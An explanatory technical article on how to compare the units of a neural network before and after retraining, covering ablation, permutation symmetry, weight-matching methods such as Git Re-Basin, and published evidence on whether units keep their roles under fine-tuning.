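# Comparing the units of a neural network before and after retraining

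## Units, activations and the two kinds of retraining

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a long series of simple calculations. Training adjusts the numbers used in these calculations, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. Engineers often train a network again later to add a category, suit a new purpose or bring it up to date. They then have an old and a new version of the same network.

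To see what retraining changed inside a network, we have to decide which units of the old and new versions to compare. The obvious method, matching them by position number, can mislead because a unit may respond to something different after retraining. *Explaining How Deep Neural Networks Forget by Deep Visualization* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a filter, a small pattern detector in an image network. Filter 50 detects eyes in the old version but may respond to faces in the new one. The paper therefore pairs filters by how much their activity overlaps on the same image, regardless of their numbers.

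### Layers, units and activation maps

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers from the layer before it and passes on a new list. Each number in the new list is the activation of one unit, or neuron. To compute its activation, a unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually applies a simple function to the total, commonly one that replaces negative totals with zero. A unit's incoming weights are those it applies to its inputs, and its outgoing weights are those the next layer applies to its activation. A unit's index is its position number within the layer.

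In a convolutional layer, the usual kind in image networks of the past decade, a unit produces a whole grid of activations. It has a small block of weights, the kernel, which slides across the image. At each position the unit multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the results. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* has a small example. The image is six pixels high and eight wide, with white as 1 and black as 0, and every row is the same:

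1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1

The kernel has two weights, 1 and −1, so at each position it subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one. Every row of the output is then:

0 1 0 0 0 −1 0

The 1 marks the edge where white turns to black, and the −1 marks the edge where black turns back to white. The kernel detects vertical edges, so it gives zero everywhere if the image is rotated to make its edges horizontal.

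Fleuret, in *Convolutions*, calls such an output grid an activation map; "feature map" is another common name. A real layer has dozens or hundreds of filters, and each produces one map, or channel. In a convolutional layer, "unit" here means the whole channel with its filter, not a single cell of the grid. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* explains that a filter needs a separate kernel for each channel in the layer below. The unit adds the results into one map. With 64 input channels and three-by-three kernels, one unit has 576 incoming weights and a bias.

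The outgoing weights of a convolutional unit are in the filters of the next layer. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016) describes how to make a network smaller by deleting units. Deleting a unit's filter removes its map, so every filter in the next layer also loses the kernel that worked on that map. If the next layer has 128 filters, it loses 128 kernels.

Dive into Deep Learning warns against reading each channel as a detector of one thing, because training makes the channels useful jointly, and a combination of channels may detect an edge. "Filter 50 detects eyes" is therefore shorthand for the filter's activations being high where there are eyes. Other channels may also take part in the detection.

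### What activates a unit, and what the unit changes

A complete description of a unit would list its activation for every possible input, which is far too many. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, settled for a finite list. They fixed a set of inputs *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₘ and represented a unit by its activations on them:

*z* = (*z*(*x*₁), *z*(*x*₂), …, *z*(*x*ₘ))

This list is the unit's response profile. Raghu and colleagues joined the values from all positions of the activation map and all images into one list when they compared two versions of the same convolutional layer. The edge detector above gives a six-by-seven map, or 42 numbers per image, so its profile over 1,000 images of that size has 42,000 entries. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2025) arranges the same information as a table with one row per input and one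 column per unit, so each response profile is a column.

Both versions of a network can run on the same images, so their profiles can be compared entry by entry. But a profile is only as informative as the inputs used to produce it. On a thousand photographs of empty roads, an eye detector would look much like a unit that does nothing. Similarly, some features in language models (single units or learned combinations of units) had been considered "dead" because no one had found a text that activated them. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) reports activating texts for some of these.

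The response profile also leaves out the unit's downstream effect, which is what its activation changes in later layers and in the output. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) separates two functions. The first maps the network's input to the unit's activation, and a response profile is a sample of this function. The second maps that activation, together with the activations of all the other units in the layer, to the network's output, and it determines the unit's downstream effect. The first function depends on the weights up to and including the unit's own, and the second on the weights after it, so retraining can change either one without changing the other.

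The inputs that activate a feature and its effect on the output can look quite different, even within one version of a network. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature in a language model that is active mainly on sentences about business and finance. When they amplified it, however, the model's output shifted towards war. The feature promotes phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which explains the link, but neither the inputs nor the effect would have been easy to guess from the other.

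They also tested the difference across thousands of features in four language models. They based some descriptions of a feature on the texts that activate it and others on the words it makes more likely. The descriptions based on activating texts were better at predicting which new texts would activate the feature, while those based on likelier words were better at helping a judge pick out the text that the model had written with the feature amplified. The gaps were often large, up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Klabunde and colleagues make a corresponding point about whole networks, which can have similar internal activations but different outputs, or similar outputs but different activations.

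### Ablation

An experimenter can obtain a unit's response profile by observing the network as it runs, but measuring the unit's downstream effect requires intervening. The usual intervention is ablation, in which the experimenter removes the unit's activation, or replaces it with a constant, and sees what gets worse.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units one at a time from AlexNet, an early convolutional network, by setting each unit's weights and bias to zero. They had trained the network to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. Overall accuracy is an average over 365 classes, so a loss of 23 points in one class lowers it by only about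 0.06 points. For more than half of the units in the same layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues removed groups of units from a larger network with the same kind of task by setting the units' outputs to zero, and did not retrain the network. They measured how well it could tell ski resorts from all other places, a test on which guessing scores 50%. Removing the four most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer cut the score from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, while accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they instead kept only those 20 units in the layer, the ski-resort score was still 77.7%.

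These results are a good reason to look at individual units after retraining. Changes to a few units can remove most of a network's ability to recognize one class, while its overall accuracy and the average over the layer may barely change. Removing a single unit can still understate the possible loss, because several units can contribute to the same task. Bau and colleagues found that more than one unit matched each of several concepts, including "airplane" and "head". When Zhou and colleagues removed the five units that mattered most to a class, accuracy on that class fell by about 28 points on average. It fell by more than 40 when they removed ten. Removing units at random made almost no difference.

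### Training from scratch and fine-tuning

How much we can learn about two versions from an index depends on the second version's starting weights. In training from scratch, it starts from new random weights. Dive into Deep Learning gives a small example in which a layer learns the edge kernel instead of being given it. The program starts with two random weights, compares the layer's output with the correct map, and adjusts the weights ten times to reduce the error. The textbook prints four runs, each in a different software library, and all end near the correct weights, with 1.04 and −0.93 in one and 0.99 and −0.99 in another.

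The four runs had only a single kernel to learn, so they were almost bound to reach the same result. But in a layer with hundreds of units, reordering the units along with their weights leaves the network's function unchanged (its permutation symmetry). Training therefore need not put the eye detector at position 50, and a second run from new random weights may well put it elsewhere or never form one.

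In fine-tuning, the new version starts from the old version's weights. Dive into Deep Learning's *Fine-Tuning* gives the standard recipe for adapting a network to a new set of categories. The engineer copies every layer except the output layer, adds a new output layer with random weights, and trains the whole network on the new data. The textbook's example turns a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, into a hot dog detector. The new output layer learns at ten times the rate of the copied layers, which need only small corrections. Each copied unit therefore has a counterpart at the same index in the old network, but whether it still does the same job has to be measured. The units in the new output layer have no counterparts, so comparing them with the old units by index would be meaningless.

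Continual learning is repeated fine-tuning on a sequence of tasks. The network learns task A, then starts from those weights to learn task B, then C, often without access to the earlier data. Small changes can add up from task to task, and a comparison of the first and last versions includes all of them.

### Forgetting, and why anyone compares versions

When a network is fine-tuned on a new task, it can lose its ability on an old one, often badly. Researchers have studied this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the late 1980s, and it remains a practical problem for language models. According to the *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), it can weaken reasoning and general ability, or compromise safety. Jupiter-N's developers built it by further training an existing open model, Nemotron 3 Super. To limit forgetting, they mixed in some of that model's original training data and text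 that the unmodified model had generated.

A test score can show that a network has lost an ability, but not what happened to the mechanism behind it, which recent work suggests may be intact. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled those in B. Recall of the A facts collapsed. Much of it returned as fine-tuning continued, before a slower, lasting decline. The model could not have relearned the A facts, because the fine-tuning data did not include them. They traced the collapse to a shift that moved the internal activations for all the old facts in the same direction. When they subtracted this shift, the collapse disappeared. The activations had changed a great deal while the model still stored the facts, so a changed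 activation is weak evidence of lost knowledge.

Comparing the insides of different versions of a network can show which old detectors have gone, which new ones have appeared, and in which layers, none of which the score shows. Engineers can then hold the weights of vulnerable layers fixed during the next round of training. Some comparisons are made only between whole layers. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) scored the similarity of whole layers, among other measures, in ten open language models. It placed the damage in the early layers' attention heads, which move information between words, and in the feed-forward parts of the middle and later layers. A whole-layer score doesn't require pairing units, but it can't show what happened to a particular unit, such as the eye detector.

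Matching units by index may not be enough to follow a unit through retraining. Suppose filter 50 detected eyes before retraining and detects faces afterward. Another filter, say number 212, may now detect eyes, filter 50 may have broadened to respond to the rest of the face as well as eyes, or the network may have no eye detector left. Comparing the old filter 50 with the new one shows a change in all three cases. To tell them apart, the researcher has to search the retrained network for a unit whose response profile resembles that of the old filter 50 and, if there is one, ablate it to see whether the output still depends on it.

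## What a unit's index identifies

Within one network, a unit's index identifies its incoming and outgoing weights. Whether the unit with the same index in a second network detects the same thing depends on how the two networks are related. If both were trained from scratch, there is a strong mathematical argument that it does not, but that argument does not cover fine-tuning.

### Three units in a different order

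Take a network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs. The hidden units replace negative totals with zero, a function known as ReLU, and each output is a weighted sum of the three activations. For the input (3, 1) the hidden layer looks like this:

| Index | Incoming weights | Bias | Activation | Outgoing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | (1, 3) |
| 2 | (0, 2) | 1 | 3 | (2, −1) |
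| 3 | (1, 1) | −5 | 0 | (−1, 1) |

Unit 3 has a total of 3 + 1 − 5 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The first output is 1×2 + 2×3 − 1×0 = 8, and the second is 3×2 − 1×3 + 1×0 = 3.

If we swap units 1 and 2, moving each unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights together, the activations become (3, 2, 0). The outputs are still 2×3 + 1×2 − 1×0 = 8 and −1×3 + 3×2 + 1×0 = 3. If we had swapped only the incoming weights and biases, the outputs would have been 7 and 7.

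The same holds for every input, because each output is a sum with one term per hidden unit, and the swap only changes the order of the terms.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, trace this observation to a 1990 paper by Robert Hecht-Nielsen and give the general formula. Let *W*₁ hold the incoming weights, one row per hidden unit, and let *W*₂ hold the outgoing weights, one column per hidden unit. A permutation matrix *P* has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a list by *P* reorders it. Multiplying by the transpose *P*ᵀ restores the old order, so *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix. The reordered network has the weights

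*W*₁′ = *PW*₁, *b*₁′ = *Pb*₁, *W*₂′ = *W*₂*P*ᵀ

and its output, with σ for the activation function, is

*W*₂*P*ᵀσ(*P*(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁)) = *W*₂*P*ᵀ*P*σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁) = *W*₂σ(*W*₁*x* + *b*₁).

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so reordering the units before or after applying σ gives the same result. The formula also applies to convolutional layers, where each row of *W*₁ is a whole filter.

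A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, which is 6 for three units and about 10⁵⁰⁷ for 256 filters. The counts for separate layers multiply, and Ainsworth and colleagues put the total for ResNet-50, a common image network, at 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹. Some language models also divide a layer into sub-networks called experts, whose order is arbitrary too. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) therefore aligns two such models in two stages, first the experts and then the units inside each pair of experts.

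A few indices have a fixed meaning. In the output layer, unit 50 stands for the fiftieth category in every network that uses the same list of categories. Group normalization, which rescales activations in groups, assigns units to groups by index, so reordering the units can change what the network computes.

### Two networks trained from scratch

Permutation symmetry alone doesn't show that two training runs will end with their units in different orders. Showing this requires three further premises. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) state the last two formally in *Independence Tests for Language Models*.

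First, the loss, the number that training reduces, is the same for every ordering of the units because it depends on the network's outputs, which reordering doesn't change. The usual penalty on large weights doesn't depend on order either.

The program draws the random starting weights in the same way for every unit in a layer, so any reordering of those weights among the units' positions was equally likely.

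Finally, the training procedure treats all positions alike. If we reorder the starting weights and then train on the same data in the same sequence, we get the same trained network with its units reordered. Standard procedures meet this condition because their updates depend on each unit's gradients and not on its index. A procedure that gave each index its own learning rate would violate it. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, meets it only on average over the random choices.

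An eye detector is therefore as likely to form at one index as at any other. If two independent runs each produce exactly one eye detector in a layer of 256 filters, the chance that both have it at the same index is 1 in 256. Knowing that it is at index 50 in the first network doesn't help us find it in the second.

Data from Zhu and colleagues fit this conclusion. They paired the units of the language model Llama 2 7B with those of other models of the same design, by the similarity of their incoming weights, and tested whether the pairs tended to follow the index order. For four models that descended from different starting weights, the *p*-values were between 0.16 and 0.60, so there was no sign of a common order. They also trained two models with the same method and data, changing only the starting weights and the sequence of the data. The *p*-values at four points in training were between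 0.64 and 0.82, so there was no sign of a common order even when the training data were identical.

### Git Re-Basin

If two runs learn similar units in different orders, reordering one network's units should align them with the other's. Ainsworth and colleagues tested this by merging networks (averaging their weights position by position).

The three-unit network shows why order matters for merging. The original and the swapped version compute the same function, but if we average their weights, positions 1 and 2 both get incoming weights (0.5, 0.5), a bias of 0.5 and outgoing weights (1.5, 1). For the input (3, 1), the merged network gives 7.5 and 5 instead of 8 and 3. If we undo the swap before averaging, we get the original network.

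They developed three ways to find a good ordering. Activation matching runs both networks, A and B, on the training data and compares the response profiles of their units. For each layer it picks the ordering of B's units that makes the total squared difference between paired profiles as small as possible:

*P* = argmin Σᵢ ‖*h*ᴬ(*x*ᵢ) − *P h*ᴮ(*x*ᵢ)‖²

Here *h*ᴬ(*x*ᵢ) lists the activations of all of A's units in the layer on input *x*ᵢ. Standard assignment algorithms solve this exactly and quickly, and they can solve each layer independently.

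Weight matching uses no data and looks for the reordering of B's units that brings its weights as close as possible to A's. This is harder because a unit's incoming weights are listed in the order of the units below it, so the best ordering of one layer depends on the ordering of its neighbors. With more than one hidden layer the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Ainsworth and colleagues approximate a solution by holding all layers but one fixed, finding the best ordering for that layer from its incoming and outgoing weights, and repeating this with the other layers until nothing changes. For ResNet-50 this took 33 seconds. In a few trials where the researchers had shuffled the units, the method recovered the shuffle exactly.

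The third method learns the ordering by training to minimize the merged network's loss. It gave slightly better results than the other methods but was by far the slowest.

They judged a merger by its loss barrier, which is the most that the loss on the straight line between the two sets of weights rises above the average loss of the two original networks. For small networks that classify handwritten digits, all three methods brought the barrier to zero. For a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, weight matching did so only when the network was much wider than usual. On ImageNet, the barrier for ResNet-50 fell by 67%. The merged ResNet-50 classified 51% of images correctly, compared with 1.4% for an earlier alignment method, which was barely better than averaging without reordering.

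Merging these networks with their units paired by index ruined performance, while pairing the units differently preserved much or all of it. A good part of the apparent difference between independent runs was therefore in the order of their units. The test is coarse, though, because it scores the whole network and not each pair of units. A failure is also hard to interpret. Narrow networks merged poorly, which could mean either that they had learned different units or that the search had missed a good ordering, since there are too many orderings to try them all.

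Ainsworth and colleagues also built a case in which all four possible orderings of the units leave a barrier. The task is to label a point positive if its first coordinate is below zero and its second is above zero. Both networks have two hidden layers of two units and solve the task perfectly. Network A tests the second coordinate in its first layer and the first coordinate in its second layer, and network B does the reverse. Ainsworth and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and they take the example as a sign that ordinary training favors solutions that can be aligned. The example also shows that two networks can have the same detector in different layers, so a comparison of units within a single layer can miss it.

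### When merging needs reordering

Recent work shows that two networks can sometimes be merged well without matching their units. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) found this for very wide networks in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*. With a VGG-11 image network sixteen times its usual width, plain averaging lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 1.3 percentage points, while averaging after weight matching lowered it by 7.0. To bring the loss barrier close to zero as well, they had to rescale the merged network's outputs, which doesn't change the category it predicts.

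Accuracy also stayed high when they shuffled the units at random before merging, so indices had no shared meaning in these networks either. Merging worked because the two sets of computations could run side by side in the wide layers with little interference, so the merged network behaved much like a vote between the two originals.

At smaller widths, the order of the units matters again. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, search for the ordering in which each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's activations. This let them merge networks with less widening, including a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, where weight matching works poorly. They try to keep the two networks' computations separate, whereas Git Re-Basin pairs units that resemble each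 other. A successful merger therefore doesn't prove that the units at each position do the same job.

In other networks, similar units still need to be paired. *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* (Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi, 2026) examines neural radiance fields, networks that each store one three-dimensional scene in their weights. Reordering units lowered the loss barrier between independently trained networks, but the correspondences between units were ambiguous, and an early wrong pairing by weight matching could spread to other layers.

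### Rescaling, sign flips and rotations

Two networks with the same function can also differ in the scale of their units. In a ReLU layer, we can multiply a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. If we do this to unit 1 in the table with the number 10, its activation rises from 2 to 20 and its outgoing weights fall to (0.1, 0.3), so it still adds 2 to the first output and 6 to the second. Its response profile keeps its shape but is ten times as large. This rescaling doesn't affect correlation, but it does affect squared differences and rules that count a unit as active above some fixed level.

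Layers that use the tanh function have a sign symmetry, which *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) describes along with rescaling. Since tanh(−*z*) = −tanh(*z*), reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. It also reverses the sign of the unit's profile, so the new profile has a correlation of −1 with the original, and comparing the inputs on which the two units are most active would show no resemblance.

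In transformers, the networks behind current language models, even more changes to the weights leave the outputs the same. Units in the feed-forward layers can be reordered, as in other networks. But a transformer's layers also communicate through a shared list of numbers, the residual stream. With a common type of normalization, we can rotate this whole list and adjust the weights to compensate without changing the outputs. A rotation mixes the positions together, so a single position in one network may have no single counterpart in another. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) found that reordering units often leaves a barrier between independently trained transformers. By allowing rotations as well, it found paths with little or no barrier, including between GPT-2 models.

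### Why fine-tuning is different

The case against indices depends on independent random starting weights, which the copied layers of a fine-tuned network do not have.

Because training treats all positions alike, there is reason to match units by index. If an engineer shuffled the old version's units before fine-tuning it, the new version's units would be shuffled in the same way. Under permutation symmetry, a reordered new version would work just as well, but that gives no reason to expect fine-tuning to produce one. For filters 50 and 212 to swap positions, training would have to rewrite the incoming and outgoing weights of both, and the final loss would be no lower than if they had kept their original positions.

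Networks that start from the same weights can still end up different. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network early in its training, changed as little as one weight in one of them, and trained both identically. The copies ended up with a barrier between them. Reordering the units did not remove it, so the copies differed in more than the order of their units. Networks that had already been through a long first training were far more stable, though how much more varied widely between tasks.

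There is also direct evidence that the order of the weights survives retraining. When Zhu and colleagues ran their test on Llama 2 and four models fine-tuned from it, the pairs followed the index order so closely that the *p*-values were too small for the computer to represent. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues (2023) shuffled a layer in each of nine networks and continued the original training for up to a tenth of its previous length. They could then return every unit to its old position by comparing weights. This was a mild form of retraining, with no new task to learn.

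A unit whose weights stay similar may still change roles, because its activations also depend on the layers below it, which may have changed. Whether and how often roles change in fine-tuning has to be measured, because it can't be deduced from permutation symmetry.

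## Whether units keep their roles under fine-tuning

After fine-tuning, a unit's counterpart sometimes has a different index, although the same index is the natural place to look. For language models, published figures for the share of units that keep their roles range from 8.5% to 75%. These figures are based on different networks, kinds of fine-tuning, and definitions of a role. The definition matters because a unit that keeps its role under one definition can lose it under another.

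### Concept labels in an image network

Real networks contain units like the filter that detects eyes before retraining and faces afterward. In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) took AlexNet trained on ImageNet, whose categories are mostly objects, and fine-tuned it on Places, whose categories are kinds of scene. They also did the reverse. They labeled each of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer with one of 1,197 concepts. To choose the label, they used a set of annotated images and picked the concept whose regions overlapped most with the regions where the unit was most active. A unit kept its role if it had the same label before and after fine-tuning.

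When a network trained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on Places, 139 of the 256 units (54%) kept their label. In the other direction, 135 units (53%) did. Comparing units by index would therefore have paired units with different labels in almost half of the cases. Unit 15 detected white dogs in the ImageNet network and waterfalls after fine-tuning on Places. Two other dog detectors, units 136 and 144, came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals.

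Most of these changes were smaller than the labels make them seem. Of the 117 units that changed label during fine-tuning on Places, 47 moved to a concept with a similar shape, 31 to one with a similar texture, 18 to one with similar colors and 13 to a similar type of object. Only 8 showed no clear similarity. Unit 15, which went from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls, was labeled "white" and "crystalline" in between. It may have responded to pale, textured regions throughout, while the concept on the list that fit best changed.

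A unit's label can also change after only a small shift in overlap if two concepts fit the unit almost equally well, or stay the same even though the unit now responds to different dogs. Zhou and colleagues followed each index separately, so the count doesn't show whether the white-dog detector survived at another index. Their fine-tuning was also heavy by later standards, with more than a million images in each collection.

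### Closest to its own earlier activations

Li, Grandvalet and colleagues (2020), in *Representation Transfer by Optimal Transport*, compared activations directly, without labels. They took ResNet-101, a deep image network trained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it separately on aircraft models, birds, cars, dog breeds and foods. They then ran the old and new versions on 3,000 images and measured the distance between each new unit's responses and those of every old unit in the same layer. For each layer, they used optimal transport to pair new units with old ones so that the total distance was as small as possible. A unit kept its role if it was paired with the same unit in the old network.

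Li and colleagues plotted the share of units whose partner after fine-tuning had the same index, without stating the values. For dog breeds, the share stayed at one throughout the network, which makes sense because ImageNet already contains those breeds. For birds, which ImageNet partly covers, the share changed slightly. For foods, cars and aircraft, some units throughout the network had a partner with a different index. The share tended to fall with depth, because a deeper unit's activations depend on more layers that may have changed. Li and colleagues concluded that units may exchange roles, "possibly in large proportions".

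The pairing shows that indices were not fully reliable for the three less familiar tasks, but it doesn't show that the units had traded places, as the word "exchange" implies. Every retrained unit must have a partner, even one with an entirely new role, and this can force another unit to be matched to a different index. The distance also depends on scale, so a unit that responds to the same things twice as strongly may be closer to another unit's old profile than to its own.

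The training method also affects the result. For the comparison above, Li and colleagues fine-tuned with L²-SP, a regularizer (a penalty added to the loss) that pulls each weight toward its old value. They also designed a regularizer that keeps the layer's set of response profiles close to the old set but lets any unit supply any profile. With this penalty, the own-index share in the layer before the output dropped suddenly at the start of fine-tuning and ended lower than under L²-SP, although the five tasks ranked in a similar order. In a layer further down, the share generally settled much higher.

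Letting units move improved accuracy slightly. Averaged over the five tasks, accuracy was 84.7% with the new regularizer and 84.0% with a version that tied each unit to its own old profile. L²-SP also gave 84.0%, and fine-tuning with no penalty gave 82.2%. An engineer who wants indices to stay comparable can encourage this by tying units to their old profiles during training, though in these experiments that gave slightly lower accuracy than the new regularizer.

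### Tokens, weights and tasks in language models

*Flash Interpretability* (Davies, 2025) reports the highest share of units keeping their roles in a language model. It compared Llama 3.1 8B with its Instruct version, which Meta had fine-tuned to act as an assistant, and found each unit's role without running text through the network. The final layer of a language model turns a list of numbers into a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word. A feed-forward unit's incoming weights form a list of the same length, so Davies passed them through the final layer and took the most probable token as the unit's role. That token was the same in both versions for 75.4% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward units.

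Unit 1,442 in layer 26 was one of those that kept its top token, "dog", and it also kept its effect on the output. In the original model, Davies could raise the probability of "dog" after "My favourite animal is" to more than 0.9 by fixing the unit's activation at a high value. In the Instruct version, fixing the same unit at 145 made the model talk about dogs whenever he asked about its favorite animal.

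Few units would keep the same top token out of 128,256 by chance, so the incoming weights of most units still pointed in a similar direction. The share of units that kept their top token could understate stability, because many units have no dominant token and a tiny change in their weights could change which token ranks first. It could also overstate stability, because Davies did not decode the gate, a second set of incoming weights that these units have, and because a unit's weights alone don't reflect changes in the layers below.

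Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, measured how much the weights of particular units changed during instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that produces assistants. They began by finding units in six tuned models whose activity predicts hallucination, meaning a plausible but false answer. A simple classifier could predict hallucination from fewer than one unit in a thousand. They then applied each classifier, without retraining it, to the units with the same indices in the corresponding model before instruction tuning. In all six models, the classifier still separated false answers from true ones better than guessing. For the two Mistral models, its score on trivia questions was above 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

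To measure weight drift, Gao and colleagues calculated one minus the cosine similarity between a unit's old and new weights, so that 0 means no change in direction. They did this separately for the incoming weights (again without the gate) and the outgoing weights, put the two results on a common scale and averaged them. They then ranked each model's units from 0 for the most changed to 1 for the least changed. A typical group of units would average 0.5. The hallucination units averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small, so they were among the units that instruction tuning changed least. In the Gemma and Llama models the averages were above 0.58, a statistically clear but much weaker tendency.

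These ranks show that the hallucination units moved less than others, but they don't measure how far any unit moved. The classifier result also applies to the group as a whole, so a few units could have changed roles without ruining the prediction. Guessing is also a lenient baseline, because in the tuned models, classifiers built on randomly chosen units were right on 56% to 68% of the same kind of trivia questions. Still, a classifier that identifies units by their indices would have failed if instruction tuning had scrambled the units.

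The figures are much lower for lists of the units that matter most to a task. *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) contrasts pairs of prompts to list 200 units per task in a base model and 200 in its instruction-tuned version. For naming capital cities, the two lists shared 14.5% of their units in Llama-3.2-1B and 29% in Qwen2.5-3B. For making verbs agree with their subjects, they shared 19.5% and 12%, and for refusing requests, 8.5% and 14%. The paper concludes that fine-tuning largely replaces the individual units, while the layers where they are concentrated stay the same.

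Even the lowest of these overlaps is far above chance. Llama-3.2-1B has 8,192 feed-forward units per layer, and most of the listed units are in its last three layers. Two unrelated lists drawn only from those layers would share one or two units. But a unit that slips from 190th place to 210th counts as lost, however little its activations have changed. A different set of prompts would also produce a somewhat different list for the same model. The overlap alone therefore can't show how much of the loss is due to fine-tuning.

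Larger components can be more stable than single units. *Unveiling Instruction-Specific Neurons & Experts* (2025) reports that the units specific to a type of instruction changed significantly with fine-tuning. In models divided into experts, however, the same instructions activated the experts in highly correlated patterns before and after fine-tuning.

Counting the units of each kind before and after fine-tuning doesn't show whether individual units kept their roles. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used a language model to classify the feed-forward units of a base model and its reasoning version, and found that each class was about as common in one model as in the other. The proportions would also match if every unit had swapped roles with another.

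### What tests of shared ancestry add

Researchers who want to know whether one model descends from another have a practical use for the order of units. The test by Zhu and colleagues, which found a common order in Llama 2 and its descendants, starts with the cosine similarity between every unit in a layer of one model and every unit in the same layer of the other. An assignment algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing π with the highest total similarity. If unit *i* has partner π(*i*) and the layer has *h* units, the agreement between the pairing and the index order is

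*r* = 1 − 6 Σᵢ (π(*i*) − *i*)² / (*h*(*h*² − 1)).

This is Spearman's rank correlation. It equals 1 if every unit is paired with its own index and is close to 0 if the pairing is random.

Zhu and colleagues ran the test separately on weights and on activations. They applied it to 21 models with the same design and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, derives from Llama 2 and had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, 37.5% as many as Llama 2 itself. Its units still matched the order of Llama 2's units too closely for chance to explain.

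But the test is too sensitive to measure how many units kept their places. Suppose only a tenth of the units in a layer of 14,336 were paired with their own index and the rest at random. The correlation would be about 0.1, and the *p*-value for that layer would be about 10⁻³³. Over 32 such layers, the combined *p*-value would be too small for a computer to represent, as it would be if every unit had kept its place. A positive result shows that the index order has survived to some degree, but many individual units may have changed.

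Anyone can defeat this test by reordering the units of a copied model, so Zhu and colleagues built a second test that doesn't depend on the order of the units. In Llama models, a unit's activation is the product of two parts, one from the gate weights and one from the other set of incoming weights. They paired the units of two models by the gate part, paired them again by the other part, and checked whether the two pairings agreed. Reordering moves both parts of a unit together, so the pairings still agree if the models are related, whereas those of unrelated models agree only by chance. With this test, they identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B its developers had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

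The same idea helps when a unit's index may no longer identify the same unit after retraining. A match between two units is much more credible if two different kinds of evidence support it than if only one does.

Merging experiments support the same conclusion as the ancestry tests. In *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem*, Sharma, Roy and Dziugaite (2024) merged image networks that had learned different tasks, such as classifying satellite photographs and tissue samples. Standard methods worked without reordering the units when both networks came from the same pretrained network, but did poorly when they came from two independently trained ones. We would expect this if fine-tuning mostly preserves the order of the units, but the evidence is indirect because a merged network can work well even if some units have changed roles.

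### Turnover when the task stays the same

A unit can drop out of a list of important units because it has changed or because the measurement is noisy. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, distinguished these causes by measuring everything twice. The study tracks sets of units during continued pretraining rather than single units during fine-tuning, but it is still the most careful record of how such lists change as a network trains.

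Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, using 35 checkpoints (copies saved during training) from 4 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The learning rate was constant over this period. The study covers 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword "for" and the function "len". For each construct, Wilam recorded the activations of all 147,456 feed-forward units on prompts where the construct has its usual role and on prompts where the same word appears elsewhere, such as in a comment. He scaled each unit's activations by that unit's ordinary spread, then subtracted the second set from the first. The 5% of units with the largest differences, 7,373 in all, are the construct's carriers.

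Wilam generated the whole collection of prompts twice, keeping the basic structures but changing the surrounding code. Within a single checkpoint, the carrier sets from the two collections overlapped by 84%, compared with 5% for two random sets. The 16% that differed is the noise unit, meaning the turnover that appears even when the network hasn't changed.

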